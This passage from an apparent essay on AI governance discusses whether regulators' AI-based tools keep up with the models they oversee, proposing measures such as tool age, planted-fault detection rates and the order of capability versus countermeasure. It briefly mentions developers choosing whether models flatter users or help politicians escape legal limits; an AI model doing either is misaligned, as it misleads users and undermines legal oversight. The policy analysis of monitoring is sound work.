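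- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

A regulator could leave much of its analysis to later AI, such as writing detailed tests for a kind of model that does not yet exist or comparing thousands of foreign laws. It cannot put off the legal groundwork, which includes the right to see developers' records, security approval for its software and an agreement with a rival state on inspections. Better AI could draft all of these in a day, but legislatures and governments would still take months or years to accept them.

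MacAskill and Moorhouse would also try to change when leaders get help from advanced AI, and what kind. Developers are already deciding whether their models will flatter users or challenge them, and whether those models will help a politician who wants to escape legal limits. Those choices could carry over into the AI advisers later governments rely on.

### Signs that the tools are ahead or behind

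Several measurements would show whether governance tools are gaining on the models they have to control.

- *The age of the tools.* An agency could publish the release date of the model behind each tool it uses. If horizons double every four months, cutting the lag from 18 months to 8 would reduce the newest models' advantage from 23 times to 4. A lag that stays at 18 months while the doubling time shortens means the agency is falling behind.
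- *Faults caught in new models.* Independent testers could plant 100 faults in the logs of each major new model and count how many an agency's current tool finds. A fall from 80 to 60 over a few releases would be too large to blame on chance.
- *Useful judgement.* If METR's staff began to adopt AI-designed evaluations for their own work, AI would be starting to help with the choice of tests as well as with running them.
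- *The order of events.* For each danger, a regulator could record when a model first showed the ability in testing and when a tool to detect or counter it came into regular use. Tools are ahead if the second date usually comes first.
- *The pace of AI research.* MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of very rapid progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. If AI reaches that point while agencies are still waiting for security approval, there may be no time left to finish adoption without a pause.

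Companies hold most of the data for the last of these. OpenAI argues that developers should have to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development, and has begun to publish some of its own data. An average would not be enough, because performance varies widely by task. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Governance tools may be just as uneven, so a government could have excellent software for reading logs in 2028 and still lack an adviser it could trust on whether to allow the next model.
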